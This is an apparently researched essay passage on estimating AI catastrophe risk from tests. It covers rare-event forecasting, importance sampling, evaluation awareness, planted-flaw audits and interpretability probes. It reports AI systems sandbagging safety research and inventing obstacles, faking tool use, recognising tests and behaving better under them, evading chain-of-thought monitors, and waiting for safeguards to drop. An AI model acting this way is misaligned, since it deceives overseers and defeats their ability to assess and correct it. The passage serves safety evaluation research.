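- Has anything changed since the tests? A repair can introduce a new fault, so developers who fix a failure and restart the count at zero are discarding evidence against the system. Salako and Muhammad cite work showing that it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix achieved nothing. If the operating conditions have changed, older evidence may still count for something. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give it a reduced weight in a conservative calculation for self-driving cars.
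- How much exposure did the tests cover, and how much will the deployment add?
- What did the assessor believe before the tests, and why? The reviewer should ask for the probability of catastrophe as it stood without the test results, and then for the figure under the least favourable prior that the assessor cannot rule out. If the first figure already meets the bound, the case depends on the reasons behind it. If the second does not meet the bound, the case depends on an assumption that somebody still has to defend.

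## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

If a system passes all $n$ tests, the lowest upper limit the results support on its failure rate is about $3/n$, because each test records only a pass or a fail. Evaluators who have a language model's parameters can also calculate the probability of any particular output, including one that has never appeared, and can run the same query thousands of times. Several research groups have used this access to estimate the rates of failures that ordinary testing would miss. To get below $3/n$, they have to assume some relationship between rare failures and the behaviour they can measure.

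### Extrapolating from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses in every test may still have an elicitation probability of one in ten thousand. Even in a set of queries with no failures, some will have higher elicitation probabilities than others, which means they came closer to causing a failure.

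Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds. It is roughly the highest value to expect among $n$ queries. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect that the highest scores grow in a straight line with $\ln n$:

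$$-\ln(-\ln Q(n)) \approx c \ln n + d.$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extend it to the size of the deployment.

On this line, $-\ln Q(n)$ shrinks by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend continues, it will fall by another third to 2.67 at 10,000 queries, and again to 1.78 at 100,000. A developer whose worst query out of 1,000 produces a failure once in 10,000 tries would forecast that the worst out of 100,000 will produce one about once in 60.

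Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, a model trained to help without refusing wrote 100,000 queries. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specified harmful sentence, which they could compute directly from the model's output probabilities. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two 2024 Claude models and their base models. The forecasts missed by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude), and 72% of them came within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, missed by a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

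The team also tested forecasts of misaligned actions. They used 100,000 system prompts to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer would gain it power, keep it running, or move its parameters elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 on questions where no prompt in the evaluation set had pushed that probability above 50%, which are the cases a developer would most want to forecast. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does when it is free to act.

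Their forecasts span at most three orders of magnitude, and all of them assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show why this assumption matters in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, an evaluation set of a million prompts will probably contain none of them, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. The line then describes only the other prompts. Forecasts can also fail badly when real prompts are drawn at random from a single pool. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, chosen to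 illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

They propose training the model itself until its worst scores follow the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. But the training can correct for a rare kind of input only if the training set contains examples of it.

### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe version

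A model can give the same harmful advice in many wordings, so the probability of one fixed sentence understates the risk from a query. Running the query many times and counting the harmful answers avoids this problem. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, running each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of the requests over 10,000 random answers to each.

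Importance sampling gets similar estimates with far fewer runs. Angell and colleagues first build an unsafe version of the model. They record its internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, take the average difference, and add that difference back in while the model runs, which makes harmful answers common. They then sample answers from the unsafe version and correct for the distortion. If the original model gives answer $x$ with probability $p(x)$ and the unsafe version gives it with probability $q(x)$, each harmful answer counts with weight $p(x)/q(x)$. The estimate from $k$ samples is

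$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 if a judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model can give two harmful answers to a query, with probabilities $9 \times 10^{-5}$ and $10^{-5}$, for a total of $10^{-4}$. Five hundred direct samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. If the unsafe version gives the same two answers 45% and 5% of the time, about 250 of its 500 samples will be harmful. Each harmful sample has a weight of 0.0002, so the weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives $10^{-4}$. Angell and colleagues report that they can estimate probabilities of this size with 500 samples, and that their method needs ten to twenty times fewer samples than direct counting. Their reference values came from 10,000 direct samples, in which an event of probability $10^{-4}$ appears about once, so the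 comparison is rough for the rarest events.

The estimate is correct on average for any unsafe version that can produce every harmful answer the original can, but it can still be wrong nearly every time. If the unsafe version in the example instead gave the rarer answer half the time and the more common one only once in a million, nearly every set of 500 samples would miss the common answer and give an estimate of about $10^{-5}$, ten times too low. About one set in 2,000 would include it, with a weight of 90, and give an estimate some 1,800 times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this under-coverage. An evaluator who sees 250 harmful samples and a stable estimate has no direct way to notice it.

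Building the unsafe version can also require examples of the failure, which are hard to get when the failure is rare. Yang and colleagues avoid this by adjusting the model's parameters with a smooth signal of how close its outputs are to the event. They tested more than 300 events on two small models, using events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as $10^{-9}$. For events rarer than $10^{-7}$ in the easiest setting to check, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including training. A probability of $10^{-9}$ is close to the $7 \times 10^{-10}$ per action that a 50% bound allows over a billion actions. But the events in the easiest setting to check were appearances of particular words or word fragments, and each probability was for a single fixed input.

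Other groups search for rare outputs without building an unsafe version of the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that runs the original model and devotes more of its samples to partly written answers that look informative. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a related technique from particle physics to a model's internal activations, because text cannot change in small continuous steps. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes an output piece by piece, guided by a score. When Yang and colleagues tried this method, it found no instances of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

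An accurate estimate for one query is also a poor predictor of the risk from similar queries. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated probability of responding harmfully of about one in a million for "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" and 19% for a rewording that asked how such beliefs can be "most potently spread". Evaluators therefore need to know what people will ask in order to estimate the risk of a deployment.

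### Replaying real traffic

Developers can get realistic queries from their existing users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations that people had held with earlier ChatGPT models, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the team used these rates as its forecast. After release, the team checked the forecast by applying the same grading model to real traffic. OpenAI announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it has begun using the method in its safety reviews before release.

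The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

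The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation gave 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that if the simulation had copied the real environment perfectly, the largest error for any category would have been about 2.5-fold. If the true rate of catastrophe per action were 21 times the forecast, a deployment that developers believed had a 5% probability of catastrophe would actually have a 66% probability.

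Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

Agents that use tools are harder to replay because their actions change files and services outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original session, a matching copy of the codebase, and records of past tool calls. When a judge model was asked which of two sessions was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

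None of this can detect failures too rare to appear in the sample. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Their search for new kinds of misbehaviour could rule out only those that occurred more often than about three times in 100,000 replies, assuming that the auditing process would detect anything that appeared at least ten times.

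### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

Someone has to think of calculator hacking, or find it, before anyone can forecast its rate. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the missing mass, which here is the probability that the next session will show a kind of failure not seen in any earlier session.

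They build on the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose an ecologist has caught 1,000 insects, 40 of which are the only specimens of their species in the collection. The estimated probability that the next insect belongs to a new species is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. To see why, take out one insect at random and treat it as the next catch. It is new to the rest of the collection exactly when it is the only one of its species, which is true of 40 of the 1,000. For an AI system, each session is a catch and each kind of failure is a species. Sessions without a failure count only towards the total number of sessions.

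Developers rarely fix the number of tests in advance. They run tests, check the result, and stop when it looks good enough. This undermines an ordinary 95% limit, because every check is another chance to get a limit that is too low by luck, and developers stop when the limit is low. With 20 independent checks, there is a 64% chance that at least one limit is wrong. Checks on a single growing record overlap, so the real figure is lower, but still above 5%. Li and colleagues therefore construct an anytime-valid bound, which has at least a 95% chance of holding throughout testing, so a developer can check it after each session and stop at any time.

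The construction works like a bet that the missing mass is below some level $u$. Start with one unit of money, let $X_i$ be 1 if session $i$ shows a new kind of failure and 0 if it does not, and let $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, set the size of the bets. After $t$ sessions, the bettor has

$$W_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1 + \lambda(u - X_i)\bigr).$$

As long as the missing mass is at least $u$, each factor averages 1 or less, so the bettor can't expect to make money and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. If the total reaches 20, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the missing mass has fallen below $u$. With $u$ at 1% and $\lambda$ at 1, this takes 302 sessions without a new failure, almost the same as the 299 clean tests that the zero-failure limit requires. A single new failure would reduce the bettor's money by 99%, and recovering it would take another 463 sessions.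 Li and colleagues reduce such losses by spreading the money over many bet sizes and starting times.

They tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. An AI judge identified the failures, which they grouped into 538 kinds. Over 1,000 simulated test campaigns, the missing mass (the probability that a new session would show a kind of failure not yet seen) fell from around 15% to below 10%, and the bound held throughout the first 3,000 sessions in 97.3% of campaigns. Certifying even that the missing mass was below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions.

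### Applying the methods to a billion deaths

A catastrophe that has never occurred in testing is an unseen kind of failure, so any valid upper bound on the missing mass also bounds the probability that the next session causes such a catastrophe. Evaluators don't have to describe the catastrophe in advance, as long as they would recognise it as a failure. But even if no session shows anything new, the bound can't fall below about $3/n$, which the zero-failure calculation already gives. It also gives a harmless new bug the same weight as a lethal one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sampling cannot bound the expected harm when an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

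Extrapolation and importance sampling can go below $3/n$, but they need a test for the failure that evaluators can apply to an output. For chlorine gas, Jones and colleagues could look for the word "bleach". No output contains a billion deaths. A DNA sequence or a change to the software of a power grid may be harmless or catastrophic depending on what happens months later. Evaluators have to look for an earlier sign, such as the model switching off a monitor. If $A$ means that the deployment includes an action the evaluators' judge would recognise as such a sign, then

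$$P(C) \le P(A) + P(C \text{ and not } A).$$

The methods in this section can help estimate the first term but not the second, which covers every route to catastrophe that the judge would miss. A developer can allow for a judge that misses half of all harmful outputs at random, since the estimate will be half what it should be. But if the judge misses one whole route, that route adds nothing to the estimate, however likely it is. Angell and colleagues warn that a strong enough misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that evades detection.

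Evaluators also need test inputs like those the system will see in deployment. OpenAI could replay ChatGPT conversations because millions of people had already used ChatGPT, but nobody has carried out a pivotal task. The method of Li and colleagues can correct for a difference between tested and deployed tasks if evaluators know how much more common each task will be in deployment and if that ratio has an upper limit. Reweighting cannot correct for a situation that the tests never include. For a misaligned AGI, the situation that matters most is a real opportunity to seize control. Evaluators could use simulated tools to present the system with an apparent opportunity, then use importance sampling to estimate how often the system would take it. That estimate would apply to the deployment only if the system treated the simulation as real.

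Importance sampling could also be dangerous at this level of capability. Schwarzer and Niekum chose to study extrapolation partly because deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during evaluation. An unsafe version of an AGI might have nearly all of the original's abilities and would be much more willing to misuse them, so running it could itself be the first critical try.

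Extrapolation also depends on large failures having the same cause as small ones. This is plausible for chemical instructions, where a weakness in the model's refusals may produce tiny elicitation probabilities on most queries and larger ones on a few. It is also plausible for some catastrophes. An agent that sometimes misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong file might misread an instruction about a reactor, so the deleted files would be useful evidence about the risk of a reactor accident. But a system with a hidden disposition to seize control might have an elicitation probability near zero on every query that offers no real opportunity, and near one on the first query that does. The ten highest scores would then show no trend to extrapolate. A developer who relies on extrapolation should therefore show that the small and large failures share a cause, for example by finding earlier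 models in which both occurred and checking whether the rates of the two rose and fell together.

These methods are best used to limit the risk from ordinary slips. The earlier allowance for slips was $10^{-10}$ per action. Suppose importance sampling shows that an agent sends an unauthorised command to dangerous laboratory equipment once in ten million actions, and engineers show that the laboratory's safeguards stop all but one in a thousand such commands. If no other kind of slip could cause a catastrophe, the product is $10^{-10}$, and the developers have met the limit without observing anything close to a catastrophe. Multiplying the two rates is valid for accidents because the timing of an accidental command does not depend on the state of the safeguards. But a system that intended the command to succeed could wait until the safeguards were down, and the probability of the command getting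 through could then be close to one.

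## Systems that behave differently in tests and in deployment

Every estimate based on a test record depends on the assumption that the system will behave in deployment as it did in the tests. This assumption can fail in two ways. The system may have options in deployment that no safe test can offer, which is a form of distribution shift (any difference between the conditions of testing and those of use). It may also recognise that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave well for that reason.

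Distribution shift can cause failures even in a system without hidden goals. When a user told an OpenAI agent not to send messages through Slack, an office chat program, the agent applied the order to security alerts too and switched them off, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). To catch this failure, testers would have had to think of combining that order with security alerts. A system with a hidden disposition to seize control when it has a real chance of success could pass every test without recognising any of them as tests, because the tests would not give it that chance.

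A simulated opportunity is informative only if the system mistakes it for a real one. Larger opportunities are harder to fake, and a capable system has more reason to doubt them.

### What a pass is worth

Call a system unsafe if it has a disposition that tends to produce a catastrophe in the planned deployment. Let $q$ now stand for the probability that an unsafe system passes the whole set of tests, and assume for the moment that a safe system always passes. Bayes' theorem gives

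$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{pass})} = q \times \frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{safe})}.$$

For an assessor who starts at 50%, or odds of one to one, a pass leaves the probability at 50% if $q$ is 1, lowers it only to 47% if $q$ is 0.9, and lowers it to about 5% if $q$ is 0.05. For an assessor who starts at 90%, or odds of nine to one, $q$ must be below 1/9 for a pass to bring the probability under 50%, and below 1/171 to bring it under 5%.

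| Probability of "unsafe" before the tests | After a pass, $q = 0.9$ | $q = 0.5$ | $q = 0.05$ | $q$ needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5.3% | 0.6% | below 9/19 |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 4.8% | below 1/19 |
| 90% | 89% | 82% | 31% | below 1/171 |

Two assessors can therefore accept the same test results and still disagree about the danger. Yudkowsky's comparison with lending someone ten dollars amounts to an argument that $q$ is close to 1 for a capable system with its own goals.

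Safe systems sometimes fail tests as well. If a safe system passes with probability $s$, the factor becomes $q/s$. With $q$ at 0.05 and $s$ at 0.5, a pass lowers an assessor's probability that the system is unsafe from 50% to 9%, compared with 5% if safe systems always passed.

Adding more tests lowers $q$ only up to a point. Suppose a fraction $r$ of unsafe systems would pass any test of a given kind, either because such tests offer no real opportunity or because the systems recognise them. Suppose the other unsafe systems pass each round of tests independently with probability $m$. After $k$ rounds,

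$$q = r + (1-r)\,m^k.$$

If $r$ is 0.2 and $m$ is 0.5, $q$ is 0.6 after one round and 0.201 after ten. An assessor who started with a 50% probability that the system is unsafe would be at 38% after one clean round and 17% after ten, and would still be at 17% after a thousand more. To get below 5%, $r$ must be below 1/19. More tests of the same kind can't reduce $r$, so the assessor needs separate evidence about how many unsafe systems would pass all of them.

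### How often models recognise tests

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by having another model count explicit mentions of being tested in this text. In March 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported such counts for a test in which a model learns that developers will remove some of its knowledge if it scores too well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being evaluated in 33% of runs of one version, according to eWeek's *AI Caught ‘Scheming’ on Ethics Test*. Models that did not reason before answering mentioned it in 1% of runs or fewer.

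In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI published a larger study of covert misbehaviour. In one scenario, an agent records values above a permitted threshold and has a motive to falsify the log. In another, a model fills in a private survey about its upgrades and must then give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse the upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking. When the researchers added or removed passages in the models' reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert actions changed.

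In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI traced where the reasoning about being evaluated came from in OpenAI's o3 model. They examined a period of training on capability tasks, before any safety training. During that period, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero. Developers may therefore produce evaluation awareness unintentionally by training a model to score well.

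Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found that the reasoning depends on incentives. In one scenario, mentions of evaluation increased over training when they told the model that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment, but not when they told it that a score below the threshold would. Later safety training did not reliably remove metagaming, their term for reasoning about graders and overseers. In a scenario where the model is asked to do an impossible programming task, the rate of metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

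Counting how often a model spontaneously mentions being tested gives only a lower limit on how often it recognizes a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) reports a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute of Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. The rate of spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, but when evaluators asked the models afterwards whether the interaction had been a test, the rate of correct identification rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. A developer who tracked only spontaneous mentions would have concluded that recognition was declining. Asking afterwards may overstate recognition, however, because the question may prompt the model to recognize a test that it had not recognized during the task.

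A low count of metagaming is also ambiguous when behaviour improves at the same time. Between the end of o3's capability training and its release, metagaming in the log scenario fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya offer two explanations: the model may have learned to act well for the right reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its other reasons. The clean result would be good evidence of safety under the first explanation and nearly worthless under the second.

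The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's system card, the document that reports the model's safety tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes this finding and another that the new model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

Anthropic acknowledged the problem in its 2026 prospectus for investors, writing that its models' possible awareness of its evaluations "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", as Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. Companies write prospectuses partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this statement doesn't show how large the problem is. But Anthropic also accepted in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests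 more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raises Anthropic's overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. To use this rating in a bound, an assessor would need a number for "low" and a value of $q$ for the tests behind the rating.

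### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Test recognition is a problem for the assessor only if it changes how the model behaves. One way to check is to suppress the recognition and compare the results. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had called out or refused tests about 13% of the time. Researchers found patterns in the model's internal activity that corresponded to ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" and weakened them while the model ran. Mentions of testing dropped, and in some cases misaligned behaviour increased, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Even then, the model behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic suspects a fairly innocent cause, that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. Whatever the cause, the test overstates how well the model behaves when it doesn't think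 it is being tested.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Opus 4.6, according to a passage in the forum thread *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Suppressing one internal pattern moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while suppressing the others had much smaller effects. A team that had tried only the others might have concluded that recognising a test hardly mattered. Some other evidence supports that conclusion. Donnelly and colleagues note that Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of openly available models when they inserted or deleted statements about being tested in the models' reasoning.

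The most informative comparison so far comes from OpenAI. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared a test of whether agents respect warnings with similar situations from real use. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, they mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

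The success rate depended on the model's guess about the purpose of the test. Infobae reports that it was 61.3% when the model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. In a separate experiment, telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The test and real cases are only approximately matched, and six models is a small sample.

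These models did not look safer under test, so the study found no sign that they were hiding bad behaviour. But it shows that a test can measure how well a model guesses what the testers want. This is bad for the calculation because safe systems that guess wrongly will fail, which lowers $s$, and unsafe systems that guess correctly can pass, which raises $q$. A more capable system would probably guess better.

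A model's behaviour can also depend on the setting without its chain of thought showing this. OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra, when doing safety research, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. They then built matched coding tasks, and the model completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. In most of the original sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, so reading it would not have warned an assessor, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes the report and a comment from Marcus Williams, who says there is no evidence that the model is acting strategically and that it may find the tasks dubious but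 be unwilling to refuse openly.

### Auditing models with planted flaws

The direct way to estimate $q$ is to count how many known-unsafe systems pass. To do this, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw and give it to auditors who don't know what the flaw is. The model must also conceal the flaw when asked about it directly because, as *AuditBench* (2026) points out, a model that admits the flaw is too easy to catch.

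In the best-known exercise of this kind, by Marks and colleagues, the planted flaw was a hidden objective to exploit errors in the automated scoring that developers use to train models. Three of four teams found it. Taken at face value, this gives a $q$ of 0.25, and a clean audit would lower an assessor's probability of a flaw from 50% to 20%. But with only four attempts, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 75%, and at that rate a clean audit would lower the probability only to 43%. All four teams were also tested on the same flaw, so the result shows something about how much teams differ but almost nothing about how much flaws differ.

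By the zero-failure arithmetic, auditors would have to find 56 independently planted flaws without missing one to support a $q$ below 1/19 with 95% confidence. For an assessor who starts at 90% and wants to reach 5%, the number is 511. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, with ten models and one team of auditors. It states that the exercise provides no quantitative guarantee and no reliable safety case. Even a perfect score on ten flawed models would leave a miss rate of up to 26%, which would lower an assessor's estimate only from 50% to 21%.

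Human auditors are also hard to reuse, because a team that has learned the answer is no longer blind. Automated auditors could repeat the exercise thousands of times, and AuditBench offers a varied set of flawed models for comparing their tools. However, the sandbagging researchers found that automated agents still had severe limitations and that people were best at detection. Several techniques that looked promising in their study, including some that inspect the model's internals, were tested only after the game ended and the auditors knew which models were flawed, and results obtained this way tend to look better than blind ones.

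A high detection rate would carry over to a new system only if the planted flaws resembled the flaws that system might have. Developers plant flaws that people can describe, and the training that teaches a model to hide them may leave its own traces. A flaw that arose by itself in a more capable system might be one that people can't describe, and it might not leave those traces. The system might also work out what the auditors were looking for. The miss rate on today's models is therefore best treated as an optimistic estimate for the new system. Planting flaws in a copy of the new system would give a better estimate, but with an AGI this would mean deliberately building a dangerous one.

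Outside auditors have recently gained more access to real models. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. One of them, the research group Transluce, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026). Apollo will spend four months assessing four claims, which Mowshowitz lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not reward subverting the developers' intentions, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Finding no subversion in the tests and finding none in internal use each count as a pass in the sense used here. The claim about detectability bears on $q$, so it affects how much evidence those passes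 provide.

### Looking inside the model

Inspecting a model's internals could lower $q$ because a system that controls its answers may have less control over the activity that produces them. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which scores a prompt by taking a weighted sum of the model's internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen deployment prompt, so guessing gives 0.5, and a probe at 0.7 would put three pairs in ten in the wrong order.

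Even a perfect score on that measure would not show that the probe detects whether the model believes it is being tested, because the probe separates prompts by where they came from and the model may not have recognised every test prompt as a test. To address this, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model, on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of AI models that add a section sign to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to stop discussing evaluation in its reasoning while keeping the sign. The presence or absence of the sign gave them a label for each answer that did not depend on what the model wrote about testing.

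When a prompt identified it as one of the invented models, the trained model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on a standard set of exam questions. Its reasoning mentioned a test question in only 17.0% of them. On a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5.0% of answers, and in 94.3% when the prompt also stated that the interaction was an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues then tried ten linear probes on the model's activations, along with two newer methods, one that translates activations into likely words and one that uses a second model to answer questions about them. None of these methods consistently predicted the sign better than chance.

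The sign is a trained habit and may not match recognition exactly, so inaccurate labels could explain part of the failure. But Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy case in several respects, because the model relied on conspicuous cues. If inspection cannot reliably find unspoken recognition there, an assessor should not assume that it would find a more capable system's hidden goals. For now, finding nothing with these tools does little to lower $q$.

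Suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested has worked better than detecting that recognition. Hua and colleagues trained a model to write computer code in one style during evaluations and another in deployment, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Because they knew in advance how the model behaved in deployment, their result is stronger evidence than the Claude experiments, where nobody could check whether the suppression was complete. Developers could repeat this check for each new model by training a copy to behave differently in tests and deployment in some harmless way, then seeing whether suppression exposes the difference. Success would show that the method works on that model for a trained difference, but it might not work for a difference the model had reasons to protect.

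Developers can also make these tools less reliable by using them in training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training a model against its chain of thought or against probes may make it better at avoiding detection. An assessor should therefore ask whether the developer has trained the model, or its predecessors, against the detector that now gives a clean result.

### Tests that look like real use

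Suppose a system could not tell a test from real use at all. It would then behave the same way in both, whatever it wanted, because it cannot act on a difference it cannot perceive. Let $A$ be some behaviour, such as taking an apparent opportunity to seize control. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the probabilities of any observation in the test and in the matching real situation. Then

$$P_{\text{real}}(A) \le P_{\text{test}}(A) + d.$$

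If a fair coin decided whether to present the test or the real situation, the best possible detector would identify which it was with probability $(1+d)/2$. If the detector were right 52% of the time, $d$ would be 4%. If a system ignored 59 independent imitations of an opportunity, the 95% upper limit on its probability of taking one in the test would be 5%. Adding $d$ gives a limit of 9% for the real opportunity. This bound is far too loose for ordinary slips over a billion actions, but it would be very useful for a hidden disposition that matters at one decisive moment, and it requires no theory of the system's motives.

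It is difficult to show that $d$ is small. Any actual detector gives only a lower limit on $d$, since a better one may exist, and a more capable system is likely to be a better one. For standard evaluations, even the lower limit is high. The detector that Williams and colleagues used separated evaluation transcripts from real conversations well enough to show that $d$ was at least 93%. In the study by Hsu and Arnesen, mentions of evaluation were enough to show that $d$ was at least 33% for every model. Replayed conversations give a much smaller lower limit, but they reproduce situations that weaker models have already encountered.

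A test environment that convinces one generation of models may look artificial to the next, according to Infobae's account of OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), because newer models more easily detect inconsistent tool responses or obstacles that seem designed to provoke a reaction. Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and realistic infrastructure, but does not think this is enough on its own.

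The problem gets worse as tests get longer. Suppose each response from a simulated tool has a 0.1% chance of being one that could never occur in reality. A test with one response would keep $d$ at 0.1%, but a test with a thousand would give the system a 63% chance of seeing at least one such error. A pivotal task that lasts two years would involve far more responses, and the system could also run its own checks before acting. To learn what it would do with a real opportunity, testers would need a simulation that passed all of those checks, including ones they had not thought of.

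## Mathematical guarantees of safety

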